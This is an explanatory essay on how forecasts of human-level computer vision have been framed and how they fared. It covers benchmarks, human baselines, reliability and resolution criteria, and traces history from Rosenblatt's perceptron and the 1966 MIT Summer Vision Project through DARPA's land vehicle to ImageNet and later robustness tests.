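# Forecasts of when computer vision will match human perception, and how past ones have fared

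## What human-level vision means, and what a forecast of it must say

Computer vision is the use of machines to extract information about the world from images or video. Since the 1950s, researchers, company founders and journalists have predicted when machines would see as well as people do. Many of the dates they gave have passed, so the predictions can be compared with what happened. The comparison depends on what "as well as people" means, and the phrase is used in several senses.

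Engineers ask a vision system for a particular output. Given a photograph of a street, a classifier labels the whole picture, for example as "traffic jam". A detector draws a box around each car and pedestrian and labels it. Segmentation marks which pixels belong to each object, and depth estimation gives the distance from the camera to each point in the scene. Tracking follows the same cyclist through the frames of a video, even when a parked van hides her for a second. In visual question answering, the system receives a picture and a question in words ("Is the cyclist signalling?") and returns an answer. Most systems that do this are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

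Each task has its own measure, and the scores depend partly on conventions. The usual measure for a detector is the area its box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If the boxes are the same size and one sits a third of a width to the side, the result is 2/3 divided by 4/3, or 0.5, which is a common pass mark. Under a stricter pass mark, the same box would count as a mistake.

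### From a benchmark to a "human-level" claim

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The best known in vision is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. A system is human-level on a task if it equals or beats a named human baseline on that task, so the term has meaning only when both the task and the baseline are specified.

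The comparison is between two percentages, and the human one is usually less reliable. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduced visual question answering benchmarks. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people behind it. One report stated a time limit for its human participants, and one gave the screen resolution.

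The way people are tested can change whether a model matches them. Kang and colleagues put 960 questions from ten benchmarks to people under different viewing conditions. In the main experiment each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards got 66.9% right. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. The researchers also ran 20 models, many of them small or several years old, on the same questions. Thirteen models beat the people who had only a glimpse, and six of the 20 beat the people who had time to look, with the same model answers used in both comparisons.

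Even 81% is not the limit of human vision. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, whereas participants in Kang and colleagues' experiment scored 60.6% at best. They saw the images at a fixed size, at most 6.7 inches wide, and could not zoom in. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because the experiment used a sample of the items and a different answer format. Still, human scores with and without zoom are both reasonable standards, and a model could easily fall between them.

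A forecast must also say which people the machine is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. That sample would suit everyday scenes but make little sense for chest X-rays, where the relevant comparison is with radiologists. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that most baselines come from whoever was easy to recruit, and suggest measuring difficulty against the whole world population instead. If a fraction *p* of all people would answer an item correctly, its difficulty is −log(*p*) to some base. With base 10, an item that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Because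 nobody has tested the whole world population, they used a language model to estimate *p* from the results of smaller groups. They also left out items that need a picture, so the scale does not yet cover vision.

The choice of questions also changes the human baseline. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) had four people attempt each of 315 questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of elementary tasks, and the average person got 80.3% right. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with others that were ambiguous or had faulty answers. On the remaining 136, the human score was 90.8%. This filtering was reasonable for a test of things people find easy, but it partly explains the higher score.

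An overall average can also hide that models beat people on some tasks and do worse on others. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can assemble local cues into a whole figure. On one of its twelve families of items, the best model scored 88% and people scored 71%, but on another, labelled M-THP, the best model scored 18% and people scored 89%.

### Accuracy and reliability

Two vision systems whose benchmark accuracy differs by less than one percentage point can have very different error rates. Suppose a camera system on a production line checks 1,000 images an hour. At 99% accuracy per image, it makes about 10 mistakes an hour, or 240 in a day of continuous running. At 99.99%, it makes about one every ten hours. If mistakes are independent, the chance of an hour without any is about 1 in 23,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) for the less accurate system and about 90% (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) for the more accurate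 one.

Reliability is how consistently a system is right over repeated trials, small variations and unfamiliar conditions. An average score does not measure it. In practice, mistakes are seldom independent and tend to cluster, for example when the sun is low or a part comes from a new supplier. If a system with 99% accuracy makes its mistakes at random, a second look would catch most of them. But a second look would catch none if the system misses every instance of one kind of defect that makes up 1% of the parts.

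*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows a more careful vocabulary from aviation and nuclear engineering. The paper studies AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, but its distinctions also apply to computer vision. It separates consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the system can detect when it is likely to be wrong) and safety (a limit on the harm a failure can do). It measures consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A system that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, so a system can be perfectly consistent without being accurate.

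Kelly and colleagues measured the difference on simple questions, more than half of which included an image. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, compared with 90.8% for the human raters. The researchers then measured how often a model was right on all sixteen attempts, four at each of four closely related questions. The average for the same five models fell to 85.8%. If each attempt had independently had a 97% chance of success, the average would have been 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, so the models' mistakes must have been concentrated on particular questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the test. The test included only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong at least once, so these failure rates are higher than users would see on ordinary simple questions. Each person answered a question only once, so there is no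 human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that every additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. By that rule of thumb, a demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time represents a quarter of the work needed to reach 99.99%.

### What people mean by "solved"

People who disagree about whether vision is solved may agree on nearly all the facts. In *Training the AIs' Eyes*, an April 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, podcast host Nathan Labenz put the question to Joseph Nelson, chief executive of Roboflow, whose tools engineers use to build vision models for their own tasks. Labenz offered a working definition in which a field is solved when we could crack any problem in it "if we really put our minds to it today". Nelson set a higher bar, counting a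 problem as solved only when a model can do the task on request, with no training for it. By that standard, he thought counting the people in a picture was solved and reading text nearly so, but vision as a whole was well behind language.

Nelson's reason was the long tail, the very many situations that are each rare but together common. Someone who wrote down everything they saw in a day would list people, cars and food over and over, and the underside of a car bonnet perhaps once a year. He cited a Roboflow benchmark built from a hundred of its users' own projects, in fields from factories to plant life. The best general model at the time of publication scored 12.5% at finding the requested objects without examples, and a handful of examples added about ten points at most. That model is now several generations old, so the number says little about today's systems. It does show how far apart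 the two definitions can be, because these were projects that people were already pursuing with specially trained models. Nelson also described how an engineer could prepare instant replay for Wimbledon: have a large model label last year's footage, then train a small, fast one that knows only players, ball, court and net. Labenz would count that problem as solved, and Nelson would not. (Roboflow earns its living in the gap between the two.)

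A third meaning is that machines match people at everyday visual tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests this with seven categories of tasks that people find easy, and describes success as necessary but far from sufficient for reliable visual assistance. A model could meet this standard and still fail Nelson's, since an untrained adult would also struggle to find flaws in a scan of a car battery.

For people who have to use a system, "solved" usually means good enough for the job. Nelson said a count that is 80% accurate may be enough for a museum that has no idea how many visitors it gets. A manufacturer of hospital IV bags, however, cannot let a stray particle through. Speed matters too. He had recently waited 40 seconds for a leading model to label each image, which would be too slow for a production line. This meaning of "solved" does not require matching human performance, so the museum's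 counter may be worth installing even if it is much less accurate than a member of staff at the door.

### Whether vision can be solved at all

Vincent Sitzmann, an assistant professor at MIT, argued early in 2026 in *The Bitter Lesson of Computer Vision* that the traditional summary of vision, "knowing what is where", specifies the input, images or video, but not the output. No test could therefore show that a system had failed at vision as such, or that vision had definitively been solved. On his account, researchers settled on classification, segmentation and 3D reconstruction because they could make progress on these problems when training a machine to go straight from camera images to actions was not yet feasible.

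He would judge perception by action instead. If a robot can empty a dishwasher after being shown how, it clearly perceived what was important. He expects vision research and robotics to merge, and explicit 3D models of a scene to become unnecessary for training robots. The "bitter lesson" in his title refers to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's thesis that general methods with massive computing power eventually beat clever hand-made ones.

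The argument depends on whether the purpose of vision is to guide action. *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a reply from a research group at Brown University, gives examples of other purposes: engineers measure manufactured parts with cameras, artists make scenes for virtual reality headsets, and scientists use vision software to record how animals behave. The group also disputes that 3D structure is a hand-made convenience, arguing that objects really do have shapes and positions, which a reconstruction measures much as a CT scanner measures a body. But it concedes that vision as a separate step may well disappear from simple robot jobs such as navigation or basic picking and placing, and that many tasks the field once thought fundamental are turning out to be artificial.

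Sitzmann is right about vision as a whole, which has no single output to check, but his point is much weaker for the separate tasks. A system that measures machine parts produces a length, which an engineer can compare with the true length to find the error in millimetres. Failing the action test doesn't show whether perception was at fault, because a robot that drops a plate may have seen it perfectly and gripped it badly. The test "empty the dishwasher" also needs a success rate and a description of the kitchen before anyone can say that a robot has passed.

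### The parts of a forecast

Sitzmann's post opens with the forecast that computer vision as we know it "is about to go away", but gives no date. In an undated profile, MIT ILP's *Vincent Sitzmann*, he says that "in the next few years" there should be much more powerful models that can turn a flat image into a 3D view a user can move through. The second forecast is better because it names a task and a rough period. But he doesn't specify how accurate the view must be or how far the user must be able to move, so a reader ten years later could reasonably argue that the forecast was right or that it was wrong.

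The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting tournaments, said in an Edge (2015) master class that prominent pundits paint a vivid scenario but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so no one can assess their accuracy. A single ambiguous verb can also make a forecast hard to judge. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from a company that sells automated forecasts, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" The driverless-taxi company could "expand" by issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and those events may be months apart. Resolution criteria, the written rules for judging a forecast true or false, must specify which event counts.

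A forecast should also give its likelihood as a number, for much the same reason. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took as encouragement. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which retells the episode, tested how losing precision affected 888,328 forecasts of world events. The forecasts became less accurate when their percentages were rounded to the coarse steps that common verbal expressions imply. The questions concerned politics and economics over fairly short periods, so the result may not fully apply to technology decades away, though a forecast due within a year or two is close to what the paper studied.

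The forecast "vision will be solved soon" is too vague to check. In April 2026 it was arguably already true in Labenz's sense of "solved" and false in Nelson's, and no later event would oblige either of them to change his mind. A forecast that could be checked is "There is a 60% probability that, by 31 December 2027, a publicly available model that has had no training on the test items will score at least 88.57%, the human average, on the M-THP items of *GestaltBench*, with the same questions and scoring that the human participants had." (The 60% is only for illustration.) This forecast covers only one family of puzzles on one benchmark, and a model could pass it and still be unfit to inspect IV bags. But on 1 January 2028, people who disagree about what "solved" means could look up the score and agree on whether the forecast came true. One miss would not discredit a forecaster who said 60%,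 since four in ten such forecasts should fail. Judging the probabilities requires a set of forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

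## Early forecasts in the documents, 1958 to 1990

The earliest forecasts of machine vision survive in newspaper reports, laboratory memos and funding plans. They rarely gave a probability and often gave no date, so nobody can score them as a set. But readers can still check each one by comparing what the forecasters promised, and by when, with what they went on to build.

### The perceptron and the press

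In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research told reporters in Washington about the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was developing with its funding at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". On 13 July the newspaper ran a second article, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" (headline reprinted in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*). According to the article, Rosenblatt said that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that reading printed pages and handwriting was within reach.

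The demonstration behind these reports was much simpler. No perceptron existed yet, so Rosenblatt simulated one on an IBM 704, a general-purpose computer. The program received an image of a square and classified its position as the left or right of the field. It was correct in 97 of 100 trials, where guessing would have scored about 50. Comparing the brightness of the two halves of the field would have been enough to do this, without recognising the square.

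A perceptron has a grid of light sensors, a middle layer of association units and one or more response units. Random wiring links the sensors to the association units, so each association unit reacts to a few scattered points in the picture. In the version Rosenblatt described that year, one set of association units pushes the response towards "square" and another towards "circle", and the set with the stronger total determines the response. During training, the experimenter forces the correct response, and the active units on that side gain strength. A new square tends to activate more of the units that earlier squares activated than of those that earlier circles activated, so the "square" total is usually stronger.

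In an article for his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) calculated how accurately the machine should tell squares from circles. With 100 association units in each set and training on 100 squares and 100 circles, it should be right 92% of the time on shapes it had seen and 85% of the time on new ones. With unlimited training, both figures would approach 88.7%, and adding more units would bring them closer to 100%.

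Rosenblatt opened the article as boldly as the newspapers did, writing that readers were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could identify its surroundings without human training. He wrote that a perceptron could, in principle, read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. He placed automatic pilots and robot passengers for spacecraft in the more distant future. But he added that such speculation could not yet be evaluated, that nobody should expect practical applications soon, and that the next stage might take "two years or ten years". He expected a working model within a year, the only firm date he gave.

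His group built a machine, the Mark I, around the end of the decade. It filled a room and had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. By 1961, researchers had used a small perceptron to test whether such machines could help interpret photographs. It learned from a few examples to identify letters, geometric figures and simplified shapes from aerial photographs.

*Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022) uses declassified documents to reconstruct how the Central Intelligence Agency's National Photographic Interpretation Center tried to turn the perceptron into a working tool between 1963 and 1966. The centre's analysts were working enormous amounts of overtime on film from spy planes and satellites, and its research staff hoped that a machine could at least pick out the pictures in which nothing had changed. In June 1963 the research staff called perceptron-like systems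 one of the most promising options, but they also found that all such systems needed each image to be at a standard scale and orientation.

In 1958 Rosenblatt dismissed systems that first bring every shape to a standard size and position as "extremely cumbersome", and proposed the perceptron as an alternative. When the centre awarded a new contract for automatic target recognition in January 1966, it did not include the perceptron. The Mark I went to the Smithsonian Institution the following year. According to O'Connor, a practical perceptron needed faster processors, far more training images and more storage, and some of these were about half a century away.

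The forecast that machines would recognise people has come true, but it had no date, so it could not have been proved wrong. Phones now group photographs by the faces in them.

Rosenblatt thought the press had damaged his work. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1961), he compared the reporters of 1958 to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and complained of an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He insisted that a perceptron was a model of the brain and only secondarily an invention for recognising patterns. His defence is partly fair, since his article contains cautions that the famous quotations lack. But he had also promised a machine that would perceive its surroundings without training, and the New York Times attributed the line about calling out names to him, not the Navy.

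### The Summer Vision Project

The best-known story about an early vision forecast is about the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1966. In the version attached to the xkcd webcomic *Tasks*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky assigns "a couple of undergrads" to make a computer identify the objects in a scene, and expects them to solve the problem by the end of the summer. Researchers tell the story too. In *50 years of computer vision*, sent to a university mailing list on the project's fiftieth anniversary, Sweeney (2016) wrote that MIT had thought object recognition simple enough for an undergraduate summer project.

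The document behind the story is a short memo by Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert, dated 7 July 1966. Papert (1966), in *The Summer Vision Project*, described an attempt to use the group's summer workers effectively in building "a significant part of a visual system". He set three goals:

- Figure-ground analysis would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos".
- Region description would record the shape and surface properties of each part. Papert thought it inseparable in practice from the first goal, because a program can hardly find an object without analysing its surfaces.
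- Object identification would name things by matching them with a vocabulary of known objects.

In July the system was to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, each with faces of uniform colour or texture, against a plain background. In August it would move on to similar objects with complicated surfaces and backgrounds, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to "tools, cups, etc."

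Papert divided the job among eleven named people. Some would write functions to measure colour and texture. Others would find connected regions with constant surface properties, trace each region's boundary and describe it as a series of curves. A cylinder, for example, would appear as two faces, one smooth and convex and the other with four sides, two of them parallel straight lines and two curves. The identification program would report a cylinder if it found that combination in its list of regions.

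The memo therefore contradicts the legend that a lone student was asked to solve vision, both on the size of the team and on the scope of the task. Gerald Sussman, then an undergraduate, did coordinate the meetings, which may explain the lone student in the legend. Replying to Sweeney, Turk (2016) recalled hearing Minsky tell a class that the group had not been so naive and had put Sussman in charge to bring in fresh eyes. The account is second-hand and Minsky was defending his own laboratory, but Papert's wording supports it.

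The plan was too optimistic, as the legend says. Papert hoped that a computer would be identifying cups and tools by the end of August, less than eight weeks after the memo. He called this a goal and attached no probability, so it is not quite a forecast. But he probably considered the timetable possible, since he gave it to eleven colleagues.

### What MIT had built by 1970

Little is known about the programs from that summer. Leslie Lamport, who later won the Turing Award, was responsible for tracking which parts of the picture the system had examined. *Summer Vision Programs* is a memo that seems to describe the Lisp code he wrote. In a note on the memo, Lamport says that he does not remember it and that it is "of no technical interest".

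The laboratory's later reports are more informative. In *1968–1969 Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert (1969) judged that, with very few exceptions, past attempts to analyse scenes by computer had been "rather fruitless". Most had cleaned up the picture, found the edges, grouped the edges into objects and named the objects, in that fixed order. Each stage passed its mistakes to the next. For example, if a sequence has five stages and each is right 90% of the time, it succeeds only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), even when a mistake at one stage doesn't make later mistakes more likely.

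Better edge detectors could not fully solve this, because the right answer at an early stage often depends on what the object turns out to be. The report describes a scene of three dull white cubes under one lamp. A change in brightness there could come from the edge of a cube, a highlight, a crack between two cubes, a reflection of one cube in another, a shadow or a spot of dirt. A person tells these apart by knowing about cubes and lamps. Minsky and Papert proposed giving programs similar knowledge and letting the later stages query the earlier ones.

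By early 1970 the researchers had a complete chain of programs. One, by Thomas Binford, found regions and their boundaries. Adolfo Guzman's program then grouped the lines and regions into solid bodies, and Patrick Winston's recognised wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks. Winston's program could also learn what an arch is. It was shown an arch, then a similar structure whose two supports touched. When the experimenter told it that the second structure was not an arch, it added a rule that the supports must stand apart. Learning structures from examples went beyond anything in the 1966 plan, but the researchers wrote that finding the edges was "still a problem".

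In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence*, dated December 1970, Minsky and Papert named three goals: analysing a desk top littered with books, pens and telephones, running an assembly line by sight, and guiding a robot through unfamiliar terrain. They wrote that current systems were "not quite ready for any of these" because the systems worked well only on very simple objects with few shadows or reflections.

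More than four years after the memo, the laboratory could do roughly what Papert had scheduled for July 1966. Its systems still could not reliably handle scenes with the objects on the August list, such as printed packets, cups and tools. Toy blocks were still central when Minsky and Papert (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, listed the "blocks world" as one of their two main experimental subjects. The two-month plan therefore ran at least several years late. That is a large error in proportion to the plan, but far smaller than the half-century in the legend, which comes from measuring the project against the whole of vision.

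Public and private statements from these years can differ sharply. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that within three to eight years a machine would have "the general intelligence of an average human being" and be able to grease a car. Minsky denied having said it. In their proposal that year, he and Papert wrote that programs could "hardly approach the competence of a small child" on any problem that required an understanding of things like space, time and people's desires. The proposal is better evidence of what Minsky expected, because he signed it and disowned the quotation. He and Papert were asking for money and had reason to play down weaknesses, which makes the ones they admitted more credible.

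Doubts of this kind continued after the blocks world. Binford, whose program had found the edges of MIT's cubes, co-wrote a critique of the field with Ramesh Jain in 1991.

### A vehicle with a timetable

In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published *Strategic Computing*, a plan with targets precise enough to check. It proposed spending about $600 million over five years on machine intelligence, including speech recognition, new chips and programs that imitate human experts. Computer vision was to guide an autonomous land vehicle. The planners compared the vehicle's abilities to those of "lower animals", which sounds modest beside the claims of 1958.

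The timetable was less modest. As the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) summarises it, the vehicle had to carry all its own computers and meet these targets:

| | First target | Later target |
|---|---|---|
| On roads | Up to 10 km/h from 1985 | 80 km/h by 1990 |
| Off roads | Up to 5 km/h from 1987 | 10 km/h by 1989 |

An increase from 10 to 80 km/h in five years means doubling the speed every 20 months. The demands on vision grow faster than the speed does. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so on the same surface it is 64 times as long at 80 km/h as at 10. The vision system must therefore detect the road and any obstacles much further ahead, where they occupy only a few pixels. It must also process each image in less time, because the vehicle covers about 22 metres per second instead of 2.8.

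The engineers planned a demonstration for each year. In 1985 the vehicle would follow a preset 2 km route on a paved road at up to 10 km/h, driving only forward and without having to avoid obstacles. In 1986 it would drive 5 km at up to 20 km/h and steer around fixed objects that were small compared with the width of the road. In 1987 it would plan and drive a 5 km route across open desert.

The project began on time, with the vehicle's first road-following demonstration in May 1985. *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (1985), by Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, engineers at the aerospace company Martin Marietta, describes the event. One of the engineers was Matthew Turk, who would correct the MIT legend three decades later. By then, a group at Carnegie Mellon University also had a robot that could follow simple roads. According to *An architecture for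 autonomous vehicle navigation* (1985), the robot found edges in the camera image, calculated where the road most probably was, and steered to stay on it.

In 1988 the vehicle's engineers reported public runs of up to 4.5 km along a paved road, at up to 10 km/h. The distance was more than double the goal for 1985, but the speed only matched the 1985 goal, and the vehicle never reached 80 km/h.

This was a clear miss, but a missed target is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it looks. DARPA wanted its military projects to "pull" the technology along, and said that each should demand an "aggressive but feasible" level of performance. *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the Good Science Project's history of the programme, adds that the planners set many benchmarks according to what the applications needed, such as sending an unmanned scout across a minefield.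 Targets based on what the army would find useful are little evidence of how quickly vision research is moving, and a manager who sets demanding targets expects to miss some of them.

DARPA also made a forecast. Its planners wrote that they believed the programme's goals were achievable, and they requested $600 million on that basis. But they gave no probabilities for the targets, so readers could not tell which ones they expected to meet and which they only hoped to meet.

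The land vehicle also shows why an early success is poor evidence for the rest of a timetable. The first demonstration had gone ahead by the summer of 1985, in the planned year, but the vehicle only had to follow an empty road slowly. This task came first because it was the easiest. Completing it on time was little evidence that the programme was on course for 1990, because driving at 80 km/h is a different task.

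### Why remembered forecasts are a poor sample

All these forecasts were too early or had no date, but they are not enough to show that vision researchers are habitually overoptimistic, because the documents were not chosen at random. People are more likely to retell a confident prediction that failed than a cautious one that held up, because the failure makes a better story. Historians call this survival bias, meaning that what remains differs systematically from what once existed.

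The effect can be large. Suppose that researchers made 100 forecasts, of which 20 were embarrassingly early and 80 were about right or too cautious. If later writers repeat half of the embarrassing ones and one in 20 of the others, readers will come across ten failures and four reasonable forecasts. They will conclude that about 71% of forecasts were far too early, when the true share was 20%. (The numbers are invented, but any large difference in how often people repeat the two kinds will distort the record in the same direction.)

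A single person's bold statements also become better known than their cautious ones. Many more people have read that the perceptron would be conscious than Rosenblatt's "two years or ten years". The webcomic has made Minsky's supposed summer deadline famous, while his and Papert's admission that their systems needed artificially clean scenes appears in a funding proposal. Quotations collected from popular histories will therefore make the early researchers seem more reckless than they were, even if every quotation is genuine.

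Documents are much better for settling particular questions than for measuring how often forecasts are too early. They show that Papert planned for cups in August 1966, that he asked for part of a visual system, and that his laboratory was still struggling with the edges of cubes more than three years later. They can also correct a legend, as the memo does. To measure how often forecasts are too early, a researcher needs forecasts that somebody collected before the results were known, such as a 1973 survey of experts, and must count the dull answers along with the memorable ones.

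## ImageNet and the forecasts made around it, 2011 to 2017

From 2010, the annual ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge gave forecasters public results against which to check their predictions about object recognition in photographs. Every team could train on the same pictures, and the organisers scored every entry on the same hidden test. Some of the best-known forecasts from these years were too pessimistic about machines, whereas those from MIT in 1966 and DARPA in 1983 had been too optimistic.

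### How the challenge worked

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest in which teams received about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, including "stingray", "cowboy boot" and many dog breeds. Their programs then had to label 100,000 test photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret.

To collect pictures of Border terriers, the organisers searched the web for the name and paid online workers to say whether each result showed one. Each photograph therefore had a single correct label, even if it showed several things on the list. A picture of a desk might be labelled only "mouse". Because of this, the organisers allowed a program five guesses per picture. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which all five were wrong.

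The winning error rates below come from Russakovsky and colleagues for the years up to 2014, and from the organisers' closing slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), for later years.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 9% |
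| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 46% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 3.0% | 17% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% | 23% |

Some of the categories changed in 2011 and 2012, so the first three results are only roughly comparable. The dataset stayed the same from 2012 onward.

Until 2012 the leading programs described each picture with features engineers designed by hand, then trained a classifier on those descriptions. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, which learned its own features from the training pictures. The first layers of such a network respond to short lines and corners, later ones to shapes such as circles, and the last ones to things like beaks and wings. AlexNet's error was 16.4%, and the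 next best team's was 26.2%. By 2014 almost every team used such networks. A straight line through the first two winners' error rates would have put the 2015 error at about 16%, more than four times the actual figure.

### Where the human figure of 5.1% came from

When GoogLeNet reached 6.7% in 2014, Andrej Karpathy, a student in the Stanford laboratory that ran the challenge, wanted to know how a person would do. *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014) describes the web page he built to find out. It showed a test photograph beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 sample pictures for each, and the user picked five categories.

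He first thought of hiring online workers, then of paying undergraduates, and then held a labelling party for colleagues who already knew the dataset. The task was too hard for any of these plans to work. Even after he used GoogLeNet's guesses to cut the list to about 100 categories, people kept overlooking the right one, and their error rates ran as high as 13% to 15%. So he did the labelling himself, practising on 500 pictures and then labelling 1,500 from the test set at about one a minute, or about 25 hours in total. His error rate was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same pictures.

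A second volunteer practised on 100 pictures, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% of them wrong. In nearly half of those errors, the volunteer had failed to notice that the right category was on the list.

Karpathy's mistakes had similar causes. He got about 76 pictures wrong. In 28 of them he confused similar animals, such as two breeds of dog, even when the animal was in clear view. In 18 he didn't know that the category existed, and in four the sample pictures had misled him about what a category included. These 50 errors are about two thirds of the total, and most of them reflect how well he had learned the categories more than how well he could see. Someone who knew dog breeds well would have avoided some of them. Another 12 errors came from pictures with several listed objects, where it was unclear which one the label referred to.

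GoogLeNet's average score was similar to Karpathy's, but it made different kinds of mistakes. It misclassified 22 pictures because the object was small or thin, like a quill in someone's hand, and 13 of its errors were on photographs with a colour or contrast filter. Karpathy made no mistakes because of small or thin objects, and only one of his errors was on a filtered photograph. Only 30 of the 1,500 pictures were misclassified by both.

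### The announcement of 4.94%

Researchers soon dropped the qualifications. In January 2015 Baidu's *Deep Image* called an error of 5.1% "human recognition performance", as if it described people in general. In February Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft announced an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, with a subtitle about surpassing human-level performance. A rectifier is a unit that passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones to zero. The Microsoft team let the network learn how much of each negative input to pass on, and worked out better starting values for training very deep networks.

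The difference between 5.1% and 4.94% is 0.16 percentage points, or two to three pictures in a sample of 1,500. Chance could have moved Karpathy's score by much more, since the 95% margin of error for a sample of that size is about 1.1 points either way. The result showed that the machine had matched one well-practised person to within that margin. Kaiming He and his colleagues cautioned that it did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. Others made larger claims, including one on a forum that year that vision was nearly solved.

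The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits ResNet as the first model to beat the human error rate. ResNet was the first winner of the annual challenge to do so, but the same Microsoft group had announced a model that beat it months earlier, in February.

Karpathy responded in an update to his post that human accuracy is a curve, "not a point", because people make fewer errors with more effort and expertise. His own error rate was one point on that curve, and his untrained lab mates' rate of up to 15% was another. He guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get their error rate down to 3%, and that 2% was an optimistic limit.

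The date on which machines matched people on ImageNet depends on which human score is used. The 2013 winner, with an error rate of 11.7%, was already slightly ahead of the second volunteer. Machines beat Karpathy's score in February 2015, but none matched the hypothetical group of experts until the 2016 winner, which had an error rate of 3.0%. These scores come from different samples of pictures, so the comparisons are approximate. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, estimated in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) that machines took three years to go from untrained to trained human level.

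In September 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues, including Karpathy, forecast that people would "soon" beat the best models only with significant effort, expertise and time. The forecast was good but fairly safe, because most people already needed all three.

### New labels, new photographs and odd angles

Later researchers asked whether the scores measured recognition or only skill at this particular test, and they first checked the test's labels. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Lucas Beyer and colleagues collected more careful labels for the ImageNet validation pictures, allowing several correct answers where a picture showed several things. Judged by these new labels, recent models had improved much less than the original scores suggested. The best models also matched the new labels more closely than the original labels did. Beyond that point, a higher score on the original labels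 may only mean that a model has learned their mistakes.

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, published the same year, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues also replaced the human baseline, training five people instead of relying on one. The experiment took a year. Their labellers first annotated 40,000 pictures with every category that applied, and the researchers then tested the five people on the full task with 1,000 categories. Only the newest models, from 2020, matched the best of the five, so the fairer answer key and better-trained human moved the date when models matched human accuracy from 2015 to 2020.

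Humans were still 4 points more accurate than the best model on the test's 590 object categories, which exclude the dogs and birds that Karpathy had so much trouble with.

The same study used a second set of pictures, which Benjamin Recht and colleagues had collected for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Models that had done well on the old pictures scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new ones, counting only their first guess, although their ranking hardly changed. Shankar and colleagues found that their human labellers did equally well on both sets, so the new pictures were harder only for the models. On objects in the new pictures, the human lead over the best model grew to 10 or 11 points.

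In 2019, Andrei Barbu and colleagues released a harsher test called ObjectNet. Photographs on the web tend to show a chair upright, from the front, in a dining room. Barbu's team paid people to photograph objects in their own homes from assigned angles and in assigned rooms, so a chair might be lying on its back in the bathroom. Leading models' accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the images a system was trained on and those it processes in use. It mattered far more to anyone planning to use a system than the difference between error rates of 5.1% and 4.94%.

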